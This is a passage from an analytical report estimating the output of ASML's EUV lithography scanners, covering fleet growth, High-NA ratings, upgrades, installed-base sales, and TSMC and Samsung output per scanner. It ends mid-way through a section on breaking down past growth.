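New machines alone could not have raised total capacity by 30%. At the end of 2024, customers had around 268 Low-NA scanners with a combined rating of roughly 39,600 wafers per hour. To raise that by 30%, each of the 44 Low-NA scanners ASML sold in 2025 would have had to process about 270 wafers per hour, far more than any model could. Bringing the NXE:3800Es already installed up to full specification would have added only a few hundred wafers per hour in total.

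In ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Christophe Fouquet told an analyst that what mattered was the capacity customers added each year. He also put the first NXE:3400B at about half the productivity of current machines, which matches the ratings of 112 and 220. Finance chief Roger Dassen said that EUV unit sales would be in the low 40s, rather than the 50 or so some analysts had expected, because customers could get the capacity they wanted from fewer machines. Nearly all the machines were NXE:3800Es, with only a handful of NXE:3600Ds.

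If a handful means five, the 44 scanners sold in 2025 had a combined rating of about 9,400 wafers per hour. On that assumption, total rated capacity grew by about 24% that year, while the number of machines grew by 16%. For the capacity added in 2025 to be 30% larger than that added in 2024, the 42 scanners sold in 2024 must have averaged about 172 wafers per hour. Between 8 and 14 of them would have been NXE:3800Es, depending on whether ASML rated that model at 220 or 195 wafers per hour. That is plausible, since the first customer received the model in March 2024.

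Dassen made a similar distinction in July 2026. ASML planned to deliver 30% more Low-NA machines in 2027, and he estimated that they would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries. Dividing 1.45 by 1.30 gives a gain of about 11.5% per machine, or 8% to 14% allowing for rounding in both figures.

The gain comes from a change of models. Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) garbles some of the model letters, but the discussion makes clear that ASML expected to finish selling the NXE:3600D in 2026 and to sell only E and F models in 2027. If half of the 2027 machines are NXE:3800Fs at 260 wafers per hour and the rest are NXE:3800Es at 230, they will average 245. The 2026 machines would then have to average about 220, which is consistent with about 10 of the 65 being NXE:3600Ds. With no F models in 2027, the same forecast would require about 22 NXE:3600Ds in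 2026. Dassen's figures are not enough to determine which mix is closer to the actual one.

The estimates below assume that ASML delivered 45 NXE:3600Ds in 2023, the middle of the likely range. They also assume deliveries of 10 NXE:3800Es in 2024 rated at 195 wafers per hour, 39 in 2025 rated at 220, and 55 in 2026 rated at 230, with NXE:3600Ds making up the remaining deliveries. They exclude upgrades made after delivery.

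| Year | Average number of Low-NA scanners | Of which NXE:3800E | Average rating, wafers per hour | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 204 | 0 | 142 | 5% |
| 2024 | 247 | 5 | 146 | 3% |
| 2025 | 290 | 30 | 153 | 5% |
| 2026 | 345 | 77 | 163 | 7% |

From 2019 to 2025, the average rating rose by 36%, or a little over 5% a year. Growth was slowest in 2024, when most deliveries were still NXE:3600Ds and the fleet already contained many of them. It recovered as the NXE:3800E replaced the NXE:3600D in deliveries. But in 2026 fewer than a quarter of the scanners in use are NXE:3800Es, and nearly a third are NXE:3400Bs and NXE:3400Cs, unless customers have retired some of them.

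### High-NA scanners

High-NA ratings have fallen since ASML first announced them. A 2023 roadmap from van Schoot and colleagues rated the EXE:5000 at 150 wafers per hour and the EXE:5200B at 220. Malik's *The Future Of EUV*, which draws on ASML's 2026 conference papers, gives 110 and 175. Part of the difference may come from the dose. 3DTested's *Intel installs industry's first commercial High-NA EUV lithography tool* lists the EXE:5000 at 185 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and the EXE:5200B at 175 at 50 mJ/cm². The newer machine therefore looks slower, although ASML puts its productivity about 60% higher.

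The reported test results also disagree. According to The Next Web's *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors*, Intel's EXE:5200B passed its acceptance test in December 2025 at 175 wafers per hour. In September 2026, ASML's head of High-NA products gave the same model's acceptance-test speed as 135. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) describes 135 as the speed in "AB mode", and gives a roadmap to 180 in that mode and more than 210 in "AA mode" by the end of the decade. AB probably means alternating between two different half-size fields that make up one large chip, and AA means printing the same field throughout, which would take less time. If so, both test results could be right under different conditions.

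Whichever rating applies, High-NA scanners fall far short of it in daily use. At 135 wafers per hour, a scanner would expose 3,240 wafers in 24 hours. Malik puts the High-NA total at 500,000 wafers in December 2025, compared with the "more than 400,000" in ASML's annual report. On Malik's figure, the scanners made about 850,000 more exposures by mid-July 2026, or about 400 a day for each of the ten machines in the field. This is about 12% of the rating, while the Low-NA fleet achieved about 16% in 2019. Availability explains only a little of the gap, since Bits&Chips put it at 84% in July 2026. Much of the work is still development. Intel alone had exposed more than a million wafers on High-NA scanners by September 2026, but ASML (2026) included tool certification, testing and research in that total as well as production.

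If the estimates for the Low-NA fleet are right, those 850,000 High-NA exposures were roughly 1% of all EUV exposures in the period, too few to affect the average for the whole installed base.

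## Gains on scanners already installed

In 2022, the Low-NA fleet was rated at an average of 136 wafers per hour, or about 3,270 exposures a day. The average scanner made 945 a day, which was 29% of its rating, compared with about 16% in 2019. Most of the growth in output per scanner therefore came from machines getting closer to their rated output. Chipmakers can achieve some of this improvement on their own, but the rest depends on ASML's engineers, parts or software.

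### Ramp-up

A new scanner arrives in parts, and ASML's engineers assemble and calibrate it inside the chip factory. Different scanners may print different layers of the same chip, so the chipmaker has to check that the new scanner's patterns line up with those from its other scanners. ASML allows a mismatch of up to 1.1 nanometres between NXE:3600Ds. Maas and colleagues plotted the mismatch for individual scanners tested at ASML's own factory. The chipmaker also prints and measures test wafers before it uses the new scanner to make products.

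Finishing setting up a scanner raises its annual output without making it any faster. Suppose a machine arrives on 1 January, takes six months to set up and then exposes 1,370 wafers a day. It makes about 250,000 exposures in its first year and 500,000 in its second, a gain each machine can provide only once. ASML has to install the machine, but the chipmaker decides how quickly production follows.

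### Upgrades and maintenance by ASML

In a field upgrade, ASML replaces modules in older machines for a fee so that chipmakers can produce faster or get more working chips from each wafer, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. A new module might deliver more light or move the wafer faster between exposure fields.

Other upgrades are mainly software. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in a July 2026 interview that much of the upgrade business was software-led and took little machine time (ASML, 2026). A scanner exposes no wafers while engineers work on it, so shorter upgrades mean less lost output. Chipmakers need ASML for both kinds of upgrade because it controls the modules and the software.

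Scanners also stop for repairs, cleaning and calibration. Longer-lasting parts reduce the number of stops, and better diagnosis shortens them. ASML listed the availability of installed NXE machines among its research priorities for 2025, and its support engineers use AI to diagnose machines and make preventive maintenance more efficient. Raising availability to 90% gives a scanner 20% more running time if it starts at 75%, the 2019 average, and 6% more if it starts at 85%. The chipmaker can help by scheduling maintenance when few wafers are waiting, but it depends on ASML for parts and expertise.

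### Changes chipmakers can make without ASML

The chipmaker chooses the dose and can lower it by switching to a more sensitive film. By the throughput formula, cutting the dose from 60 to 40 mJ/cm² would raise an NXE:3600D from 105 to 136 wafers per hour, a gain of 30% with no change to the machine. Print quality limits how far the dose can be cut, because fewer photons reach each feature at a lower dose, which increases random variation and makes more features defective.

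A chipmaker can also get more light to the wafer with a better pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps particles off the mask. An EUV mask is a mirror, so light crosses the membrane twice. A membrane that transmits 90% of the light each time passes 81% in total, and one that transmits 94% passes 88%. Maas and colleagues' pellicle roadmap shows transmission rising from above 90% to above 94%. Companies other than ASML make some of the membranes. If ASML's ratings assume no pellicle, going from 90% to 94% would raise an NXE:3600D's output from about 142 to 150 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm². TSMC has reported gains from both lower doses and better pellicles.

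A scanner's output also depends on how promptly wafers and masks reach it. Wafers usually travel through a factory in batches of up to 25, and the scanner can't start a batch until another machine has coated the wafers and the right mask is ready. An NXE:3600D running at its rating finishes 25 wafers in 9.4 minutes, so a one-minute wait between batches would cut its output by about 10%. The same wait would cut the output of an NXE:3800E running at 230 wafers per hour by 13%, because each batch takes only 6.5 minutes. An upgrade can therefore deliver less than its full gain if the rest of the factory doesn't keep up. Chipmakers can reduce the delays without ASML by improving scheduling, adding coating machines or keeping a larger stock of wafers waiting.

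### The busiest scanners

Maas and colleagues reported a record day and a record week, both on an NXE:3600D. These records show how much a scanner can produce when nearly everything goes right.

| | Wafers per day | Share of the NXE:3600D's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed for 24 hours | 3,840 | 100% |
| Best day, February 2022 | over 3,000 | 78% |
| Best week, June 2022 | over 2,900 | 76% |
| Half a million wafers a year | 1,370 | 36% |
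| Average scanner of any model, 2022 | 945 | 25% |

At 160 wafers per hour, 3,000 exposures take 18 hours and 45 minutes. The scanner could have run at its rated speed and stood idle for the other five hours of the day, or run more slowly with hardly any stops. The record week narrows the possibilities a little, because it required an average of 121 wafers per hour around the clock, which the formula allows only at doses below about 49 mJ/cm². At 45 mJ/cm², the scanner would have had to spend about 95% of the week exposing wafers.

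At this pace, a scanner would expose 1.06 million wafers in a year. But the record comes from the best week of the best machine among roughly 150, and a chipmaker may be able to prepare for such a week by lining up enough wafers and postponing maintenance.

The number of scanners that expose more than half a million wafers in a year is better evidence of sustained output. Few scanners can reach that total unless they run from the start of the year, so the best comparison is with the number of scanners shipped at least six months before the year began.

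| Year | Shipped at least six months before the year began | Scanners above half a million wafers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38 | 1 | 3% |
| 2021 | 62 | 15 | 24% |
| 2022 | 102 | 51 | 50% |

Faster new models explain part of the jump in 2022. If ASML switched to the NXE:3600D in mid-2021, as assumed earlier, it shipped 25 of them in the second half of that year. Even if all 25 passed half a million wafers in 2022, the other 26 scanners above that level were NXE:3400Bs or NXE:3400Cs. In that extreme case, the share of older scanners above half a million would have risen only from 24% in 2021 to 25% in 2022.

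But probably not all 25 reached that level. Twelve of them shipped in the last quarter of 2021. A scanner that left ASML in mid-November and took six months to set up would have needed about 2,200 exposures a day for the rest of 2022. If none of the twelve reached it, at least 38 of the 51 scanners were older models, or 37% of the older scanners that had been available all year. The older scanners were therefore probably still improving in 2022.

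### Why the average scanner falls so far short

Ramp-up and downtime explain only part of the gap between 3,270 and 945 exposures a day. In 2022, about 16% of the fleet was still ramping up. Availability was a little under 90%. Chipmakers rarely disclose their average dose, so the table below uses two values, both above the rated 30 mJ/cm².

| Exposures per scanner per day, 2022 | Dose of 45 mJ/cm² | Dose of 60 mJ/cm² |
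|---|---|---|
| Rated speed around the clock | 3,270 | 3,270 |
| After allowing for ramp-up | 2,730 | 2,730 |
| After allowing for downtime | 2,460 | 2,460 |
| After allowing for the higher dose | 1,920 | 1,580 |
| Actual output | 945 | 945 |

Even if chipmakers used twice the dose that ASML's ratings assume, the average scanner would still have made 40% fewer exposures than it could have. At a dose of 45 mJ/cm², it would have made about 50% fewer.

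Idle time is probably the largest part of what remains. A working scanner can sit idle because the coating machine is down, the mask is in use elsewhere or the factory has no orders to fill. Some scanners belonged to research centres or to chipmakers still developing their EUV processes, and had far fewer wafers to expose. Smaller fields and dirty collectors would also have slowed the machines.

The effect of test wafers on the gap depends on whether ASML includes them in its total of wafers exposed. Chipmakers expose these wafers to check focus, dose and alignment. ASML probably counts them, in which case exposing them does not add to the gap, but the time the scanner waits for engineers to measure them and adjust the settings does. If ASML leaves them out, all the time spent on test wafers widens the gap.

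The record week suggests that the factory causes more of the idle time than the scanner does. With enough wafers and few stops, an NXE:3600D could make three times as many exposures as the average machine. Chipmakers may still have good reasons to leave some of that capacity unused. If a factory keeps every scanner busy, wafers queue for longer and there is no spare capacity when a scanner breaks down.

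### The upgrade record

Maas and colleagues' 2023 roadmap lists the original ratings of the NXE:3400B and NXE:3400C and three productivity packages, with throughputs of 137, 145 and 160 wafers per hour. The 137-wafer package almost certainly belongs to the NXE:3400B, because it would add only two wafers per hour to an NXE:3400C. The other two fit the NXE:3400C.

| Scanner | Wafers per hour before | Wafers per hour after | Gain | Evidence |
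|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 112 | 137 | 22% | Package on the 2023 roadmap |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 145 | 7% | Package on the 2023 roadmap |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 160 | 19% | Package on the 2023 roadmap |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 185 | 16% | Test at ASML, late 2022 |
| NXE:3800E | 195 | 220 | 13% | Field upgrades, mostly finished by mid-2025 |
| NXE:3800E | 220 | 230 | 5% | Shown at some customers by January 2026 |

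With the larger package, an NXE:3400C would match the rating of a new NXE:3600D. It is unclear how many customers bought the packages, but they could have raised the fleet's average rating in 2022 by at most 12%. If ASML had upgraded all 45 NXE:3400Bs to 137 wafers per hour and all 57 NXE:3400Cs to 160 before that year, the average would have been 153 instead of 136. Output per scanner had more than doubled since 2019, so upgrades to these models can explain only a small part of the growth.

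The more reflective collector that ASML tested in late 2022 shortened the NXE:3600D's time per wafer from 22.5 to 19.5 seconds. If movement and wafer exchange still took 10.7 seconds, about a third more light must have reached the wafer each second. That is a large gain for one mirror, so the test machine may already have been running faster than its rating. The roadmap lists no package for 185 wafers per hour on the NXE:3600D. The test also took place in ASML's factory, which makes it weaker evidence than a result from a customer's factory.

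The best-documented field upgrades raised the first NXE:3800Es from 195 to 220 wafers per hour. The work was already under way when ASML (2025) reported its second-quarter results, and ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) records many completed upgrades in the first half of the year. ASML said on its July call that it had completed most of the upgrades, and Silicon Canals reported that the company aimed to finish the rest by the end of 2025.

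In January 2026, ASML described 220 wafers per hour as the NXE:3800E's final throughput but added that some customers' machines had reached 230. By April, ASML (2026) had raised the model's throughput to 230.

These upgrades did little for the fleet because there were still few NXE:3800Es. Upgrading 20 of them would have added only 1.3% to the fleet's combined rating at the end of 2024. Upgrades of this kind would also run out soon after new deliveries stopped, because ASML was bringing recently delivered machines, which it had shipped below their full specification, up to the promised speed.

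Demand for upgrades is broader in 2026. Customers want more chips than their factories can make, and an upgrade takes up no extra floor space. According to StatementDog's transcript of the July call, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said ASML offered upgrades for every version of its Low-NA scanners. Customers were asking for more upgrades, and ASML planned new ones for 2027 and 2028. Fouquet expected new scanners to go mainly to 2-nanometre and later 1.4-nanometre production, while many of the upgrades would go to machines making earlier generations of chips. Older scanners were therefore getting faster too, although ASML did not say how many it had upgraded or by how much.

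### Installed-base sales as a rough indicator

ASML reports service and upgrade income together as installed-base sales. ASML (2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024, and the company's annual report gives the 2025 figure. The 2026 figure is the sum of four quarters. ASML reported €2.5 billion for the first quarter and €2.8 billion for the second, and the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives €3.3 billion for the third and an expected €3.7 billion for the fourth.

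| Year | Installed-base sales | Growth | Average number of Low-NA scanners | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €5.6 billion | | 204 | |
| 2024 | €6.5 billion | 16% | 247 | 21% |
| 2025 | €8.2 billion | 26% | 290 | 17% |
| 2026 | about €12.3 billion | about 50% | 345 | 19% |

Service revenue tends to grow with the number of machines, so sudden jumps in installed-base sales usually come from upgrades. These sales rose by 39% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, far faster than the fleet could have grown, and ASML credited additional upgrades for its better-than-expected results that quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, installed-base sales were €400 million above ASML's forecast, again mainly because of upgrades. Fouquet called the strength of the modernisation business surprising (trend.at, *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal*, 2026).

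This spending can be converted into throughput only roughly. heise online put the price of a normal EUV scanner at €160 million to €180 million, which for an NXE:3800E at 220 wafers per hour is about €0.8 million for each wafer per hour. If customers paid the same rate for upgrades, and if the whole €4 billion increase in 2026 came from faster EUV scanners, the upgrades would add about 5,000 wafers per hour, or 9% of the fleet's combined rating.

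Both assumptions could be wrong. Part of the €4 billion comes from servicing a larger fleet, and part from DUV machines. Some upgrades improve the accuracy of the pattern without making the scanner faster. Upgrades, especially software, could also cost much less than a new machine for each extra wafer per hour, in which case the same money would buy more capacity. ASML has also agreed higher prices with its main customers from 2027. If these apply to upgrades, revenue could rise without any additional wafers.

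Installed-base sales rose in 2025 partly because ASML brought NXE:3800Es it had already sold up to full specification. It had delivered many of these scanners below full specification and recorded a substantial part of their revenue as upgrades instead of system sales.

Higher sales can also result from higher output, since ASML attributed part of its 2025 growth to certain customers using their machines more. A chipmaker can expose more wafers without buying an upgrade by lowering its dose or keeping its scanners better supplied.

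## What chipmakers have disclosed about their own scanners

TSMC owns more than half of the world's EUV scanners. In May 2024, it disclosed how much their output had grown since it began EUV production in 2019. In *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*, Shilov (2024) compiled the figures from the company's European symposium.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's scanners | 1 | 10 |
| TSMC's EUV wafer output | 1 | 30 |
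| Wafers per day per scanner | 1 | 2 |
| Particle contamination of masks | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the world's installed scanners | 42% | 56% |

Except for the shares, these figures are multiples of the 2019 level. Neither TSMC nor ASML has disclosed how many scanners TSMC has, according to *TSMC now reportedly operates over half of global EUVs, weighs high-NA adoption* (Liang and Ke, 2024).

Reports differ on the 2023 share. Frazzoli (2024), in *Innovations from the 2024 TSMC Technology Symposium*, also reported 56% from the European event, and Liang and Ke cite a TSMC statement with the same number. But TrendForce's *TSMC Says Tripling 3nm Capacity This Year Still Not Enough* (2024), which covers a TSMC event in Taiwan nine days later, gives 65%. TSMC had claimed 65% of the world's EUV wafers in 2021, so TrendForce may have confused the two shares.

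The larger problem is that the growth figures are inconsistent. Ten times as many scanners, each exposing twice as many wafers a day, should produce twenty times as many wafers, not thirty. Output per scanner grew by 19% a year if it doubled in four years, or by 32% a year if it tripled.

### When in 2019 the count began

ASML's shipment totals help date the starting point. ASML had shipped 217 to 235 Low-NA scanners by the end of 2023, and 56% of that is 122 to 132. The size of the increase depends heavily on which 2019 count TSMC used, because the world's fleet nearly doubled that year.

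| Date in 2019 | Scanners shipped worldwide | TSMC's 42% | Increase by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 27 | 11 | 11 to 12 times |
| End of March | 31 | 13 | 9 to 10 times |
| End of June | 38 | 16 | about 8 times |
| End of December | 53 | 22 | 5 to 6 times |

A tenfold increase fits if TSMC counted from early 2019, when it would have had about 13 scanners, to a total of about 130 in 2023. It doesn't fit if TSMC counted from the end of 2019, because ten times the 22 scanners it would have had by then is 220, nearly all that ASML had shipped to all customers by the end of 2023.

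TSMC may count only scanners whose setup is complete. Both totals would then be smaller, and the same calculation would give a date around mid-2019, when TSMC's N7+ process had just entered volume production.

Other estimates of TSMC's fleet are similar but add little independent evidence. Liang and Ke cite industry sources who put it at 84 scanners in 2022 and more than 100 in 2023, and who estimated about 10 for 2019 by working back from those numbers. Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* gives 130 for mid-2024 without explaining where the number comes from.

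### Why ten times two does not make thirty

Rounding could explain the gap, but only if all three of TSMC's numbers were close to the limits of their rounding. For example, 10.4 rounds down to ten, 2.4 rounds down to two, and their product, about 25, could round up to thirty.

Using average scanner counts widens the gap. TSMC's 42% and 56% shares give averages of about 16 scanners in 2019 and 114 in 2023, a sevenfold increase. Doubling output per scanner would therefore raise total output only about fourteenfold.

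The late start of production explains more, because TSMC made EUV chips in volume for only the last six to nine months of 2019. If the wafers-per-day figure describes scanners in production and the wafer output figure is the total for the calendar year, the fourteenfold increase becomes 19- to 28-fold. A slow ramp-up could account for the rest.

ASML's worldwide totals also suggest that the thirtyfold figure starts from a partial count. The world's scanners made about 6 million exposures in 2019 and, on the earlier estimates, between 58 and 68 million in 2023. Even if TSMC had made all 68 million, thirtyfold growth would put its 2019 output at 2.3 million, or 38% of that year's total. If it made a more realistic 65% of the 2023 exposures, its 2019 output would have been at most 1.5 million, about a quarter of the total. A share that small is hard to believe for a company that had 42% of the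 scanners and, by its own estimate, had made about 60% of all EUV wafers by mid-2020.

TSMC probably left out wafers it exposed for development in 2019, or compared 2023 with a few months early in 2019. It did plenty of development work that year. In its 2019 annual report, TSMC wrote that its researchers were still helping the factory resolve the remaining EUV production issues for its 5-nanometre process.

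The gap would be even wider if TSMC had counted finished wafers instead of exposures. *TSMC Manufacturing Update* (Frumusanu, 2021) reports that the 5-nanometre process uses EUV for more layers than the 7-nanometre processes did, so thirty times as many finished wafers would have needed more than thirty times as many exposures.

The doubling is the better measure of output per scanner because TSMC stated it directly, whereas the tripling comes from dividing two numbers that may cover different periods or kinds of wafer. The doubling is also close to the worldwide gain of 2.0 to 2.4 times between 2019 and 2022.

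The thirtyfold increase is an even poorer measure of growth in TSMC's chip output. Wang (2024), in *Semiconductor revenue to grow by 10%*, reported that TSMC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below was growing by 25% a year from 2020 to 2024, to about 2.4 times its 2020 level. EUV output grew faster partly because EUV was replacing DUV in the same family of processes. Frumusanu reported that N6, which uses some EUV, made up 15% of TSMC's 7-nanometre capacity at the end of 2020, and that TSMC expected its share to reach about half by the end of 2021.

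### A weak final year

The downturn makes 2023 an awkward year to end on. According to the *Operational Highlights* chapter of TSMC's 2023 annual report, the company produced 11 to 12 million wafers that year and had capacity for 16 to 17 million. In 2022, it produced 15 to 16 million, which was all its capacity allowed.

If TSMC's EUV scanners were as underused as its factories overall, they ran at about 70% of capacity. If their actual output still doubled, their output at full use would have nearly tripled. But TSMC doesn't publish EUV utilization separately, and the twofold gain may refer to what a scanner can produce on a busy day, in which case weak demand would not have affected it.

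### TSMC's scanners compared with everyone else's

TSMC had earlier disclosed its shares of both scanners and wafers, which allow a comparison of its average scanner with the rest of the world's. Cutress reported in August 2020 that TSMC had about 50% of installed EUV scanners and had made about 60% of all EUV wafers to date. In June 2021, Frumusanu gave the shares as 50% and 65%.

By August 2020, TSMC had made 60% of the world's EUV wafers with half of the world's EUV scanners. Its average scanner had therefore produced 1.5 times as many wafers as the average scanner elsewhere (60 ÷ 40).

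| Date | TSMC's share of scanners | TSMC's share of EUV wafers | Its output per scanner compared with others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | about 50% | about 60% | 1.5 times |
| June 2021 | 50% | 65% | 1.9 times |

TSMC is probably counting exposures rather than individual wafers. *TSMC Shares Major EUV Chipmaking Lead and Plans For 2nm Production Plant* (Zafar, 2021) gives the company's term as "wafer move", which in a chip factory means one wafer going through one step of the process.

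The wafer shares are cumulative, so they understate how quickly TSMC was pulling ahead. Its share of all wafers ever exposed rose from 60% to 65% in a year, so its share of that year's wafers must have been higher than 65%. If the worldwide total rose evenly within each year, it was about 18 million exposures in mid-2020 and 42.5 million in mid-2021. TSMC's total would then have grown from 10.8 million to 27.6 million, which is 69% of all exposures made in between. Its average scanner would have produced 2.2 times as much that year as the average scanner elsewhere.

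This does not show that TSMC was twice as good at running the same machine, because many of its rivals' scanners were getting little use. Cutress wrote that Intel would not use EUV in production until the following year, and that some chipmakers had machines waiting to be installed. He had seen predictions that Intel already owned at least ten scanners, but could not confirm them.

If Intel's ten scanners were nearly idle, they would account for most of the 2020 gap. Cutress estimated that ASML had shipped 71 scanners by mid-2020, of which TSMC had about 35 and everyone else about 36. Without Intel's ten, the other companies made 40% of the wafers with about 26 scanners, and TSMC's advantage in wafers per scanner falls from 1.5 times to 1.1. In 2021, when the fleet averaged about 104 scanners, leaving out ten reduces the advantage from 1.9 times to 1.5.

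TSMC's share of scanners was also lower in 2019 than in 2020, so it made its 60% of all wafers with less than half of the scanner time. The simple calculation therefore understates its advantage. Both shares are TSMC's own estimates. Cutress reported that TSMC worked out its share of scanners from ASML's public statements and its own purchase records.

With those reservations, the worldwide average for 2021, 318,000 exposures per scanner, can be split into one average for TSMC and one for everyone else. With half the scanners and 65% of the exposures, TSMC would have averaged about 413,000 per scanner, or 1,130 a day. Everyone else would have averaged 223,000, or 610 a day. If the others had matched TSMC, the worldwide average would have been 30% higher without any new or faster scanners.

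Some of that potential has probably been used since then. Intel and other companies have had several more years to move their scanners from development into production, and strong demand in 2026 gives them less reason to leave scanners idle. TSMC's later disclosures include its share of scanners but not its share of wafers, so they don't show how much of the gap remains.

The same arithmetic suggests that TSMC made most of its gains early. If it made 60% of the world's exposures in 2019 with 42% to 50% of the scanners, each of its scanners averaged about 510 to 610 exposures a day. Doubling that gives 1,020 to 1,220, and TSMC was already at around 1,130 in 2021. The estimate is rough because the 60% covers all wafers up to mid-2020, not 2019 alone, but it fits the worldwide average, which rose quickly until 2021 and slowly in 2022.

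### Samsung and the other chipmakers

Samsung disclosed output per scanner before TSMC did, but gave a daily rate rather than a gain over time. In October 2018, WikiChip Fuse's *Samsung 7nm Enters Risk Production, Talks Roadmap, Scaling Boosters* reported that Samsung's NXE:3400B scanners had each reached 1,500 wafers a day, the level Samsung considered ready for production. AnandTech's *Samsung Starts Mass Production of Chips Using Its 7nm EUV Process Tech* gave the same number. A month earlier, Shilov's *Samsung Foundry Updates* (2018) had reported that wafers per day were in line with Samsung's targets, but that the company would not disclose how many scanners it had.

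Samsung's 1,500 wafers a day is higher than TSMC's estimated average three years later, but Samsung cannot have kept it up for long. A scanner exposing 1,500 wafers every day would make about 550,000 exposures in a year, and no scanner anywhere passed 500,000 in 2019. The figure is better understood as what a scanner could do on a good day when it had enough wafers.

Samsung's daily output was still well below what the scanner's hourly speed would allow. According to a conference report published by Cadence, a chip-design software company, Samsung's scanners processed 104 wafers per hour with a 140-watt light source. Samsung expected 140 per hour at 250 watts, and availability above 90% by the end of 2018. Under the throughput formula, both speeds are consistent with a dose of about 20 mJ/cm². At 140 wafers per hour, a scanner would expose 3,360 in 24 hours, more than twice Samsung's daily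 figure.

WikiChip Fuse attributed the shortfall to a much higher dose in production, around 55 mJ/cm². At that dose, the formula gives roughly 2,100 wafers a day for a scanner with a 250-watt source, so 1,500 would mean the scanner was exposing wafers about 70% of the time. That is plausible, but a lower dose with more idle time would give the same result.

The market shares TSMC has disclosed combine Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron into one group, so we can't use them to rank these companies against each other. We can't use Intel's wafer count for its High-NA scanners either, because it covers a different kind of machine.

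### Dose, photoresist and pellicles

TSMC credited its higher output partly to tuning the dose and the photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, but did not say how far it lowered the dose. A scanner that delivers 1.5 watts to the wafer, as the NXE:3400C does, takes 43 seconds per wafer at 60 mJ/cm². Ten of those seconds go to stage movement and wafer exchange, which a lower dose doesn't shorten, so halving the total time through dose alone would require a dose of about 21 mJ/cm². Such a large cut is unlikely because low doses cause defects, so other improvements must have contributed to the doubling.

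TSMC also credited its pellicles and reported a tenfold drop in particle contamination since 2019. A particle that gets past the pellicle and onto the mask can print the same defect in every field of every wafer until someone finds it, so cleaner masks mean fewer interruptions for inspection and cleaning.

It began using pellicles of its own design in 2019 and used them more widely in 2020, according to Frumusanu. In 2021, it planned to double its capacity to make them.

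| TSMC's pellicles | Compared with commercial pellicles |
|---|---|
| Wafers exposed per pellicle | 4.5 times as many |
| Lifespan | 4 times as long |
| Defects | 80 times fewer |

As Frazzoli makes clear, these multiples compare TSMC's pellicles with commercial ones. They don't measure gains since 2019 or changes in the scanner itself. If TSMC measures lifespan in days, 4.5 times the wafers over four times the life is only about 12% more wafers per day.

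Replacing pellicles less often saves little scanner time. If a commercial pellicle lasts for 10,000 exposures and replacing it stops a scanner for an hour, a scanner making 1,500 exposures a day would lose one hour in 160. Making the pellicle last 4.5 times as long would recover about 0.5% of the scanner's time. The larger benefit probably comes from fewer contaminated masks, but TSMC has not said how many scanner hours that saves.

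Pellicles have also become more transparent. In 2018, the available membranes let through less than 80% of the light, and WikiChip Fuse reported that Samsung did not use them. Light passes through the pellicle twice, so a membrane that lets through 78% each time would leave only 61%. By the third quarter of 2023, Samsung's pellicles let through 90%, and the company was aiming for 94% to 96%, according to DIGITIMES (2023). Reaching 96% would raise the throughput of an NXE:3600D by about 8% at a dose of 30 mJ/cm², and slightly more at higher doses.

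Masks also limited output in the early years. Frumusanu reported that EUV masks had needed repair or replacement sooner than DUV masks, which reduced the time available for production, and that TSMC expected the two to last about equally long by the end of 2021. TSMC's 2022 annual report mentions more durable masks and a dry cleaning method, but again does not link either to a number of wafers.

Tom's Hardware also suggests predictive maintenance, better job scheduling, less vibration and improved cooling as causes, but it calls its explanation speculation, since TSMC has not published the details. None of the reports on the 2024 disclosure lists ASML's faster models as a cause, although TSMC received about nine in ten of its scanners after early 2019, many of them newer models.

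### TSMC since 2023

The latest figure found for TSMC's output per scanner is in the 2024 disclosure. TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2024 that it had continued to use its EUV scanners more efficiently, but it did not say by how much.

TSMC's EUV fleet has kept growing. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Invests over USD 12.3 Billion in EUV* (2024) cited a press report that TSMC would receive more than 60 EUV scanners in 2024 and 2025. That would bring its total to about 190, or roughly 60% of the Low-NA scanners ASML had delivered by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware estimated the total at around 200.

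TSMC's energy-saving programme gives an indirect clue to how busy its scanners are. In 2025, the company began introducing a system that adjusts a scanner's power use to the needs of production. The system cuts power by 44% at a given moment, and in a trial at one factory it saved 8% of a scanner's yearly energy. If it lowers power whenever a scanner has no wafers to expose, the scanners in the trial spent about 18% of their time (8 ÷ 44) in that state. TSMC doesn't say exactly when the power drops, and short pauses between batches may not count, so the true idle time could be higher. Still, 18% would be much less unused time than the average scanner had in 2022.

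TSMC plans to use High-NA scanners in high-volume production from 2030, according to ASML and TSMC (2026). Until then, nearly all its EUV production will depend on Low-NA machines.

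## Dividing past growth between new scanners and better ones

Between 2019 and 2022, yearly EUV exposures rose from 6 million to 52 million. About 63% of that growth came from more scanners, 9% from newer models being faster, and 28% from scanners getting closer to their rated output. The 28% is the least certain of the three. Almost all of that improvement happened in 2020 and 2021.

### Why growth factors multiply

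The number of exposures is the number of scanners multiplied by their average rating, the hours in the period and the fraction of the rating they achieve, so growth in one of these multiplies growth in the others. For example, a scanner that ASML delivered in 2021 added more exposures than it would have in 2019, because the chipmaker that received it had learned to run EUV better.

The average number of scanners rose by 292%, the average rating by 21% and the fraction achieved by 83%. Exposures rose by 767%, more than the 396% sum of those increases, because the growth factors multiply: 3.92 × 1.21 × 1.83 = 8.7.

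Changing one factor at a time doesn't give a clear answer either, because the result depends on which factor changes first. If only the number of scanners had grown, exposures would have reached 23.5 million in 2022. By that calculation, the extra scanners account for 17.5 million of the 46 million added exposures, or 38%. But if output per scanner rises first, exposures reach only 13.3 million, and the extra scanners account for the 38.7 million added after that, or 84%.

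Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:
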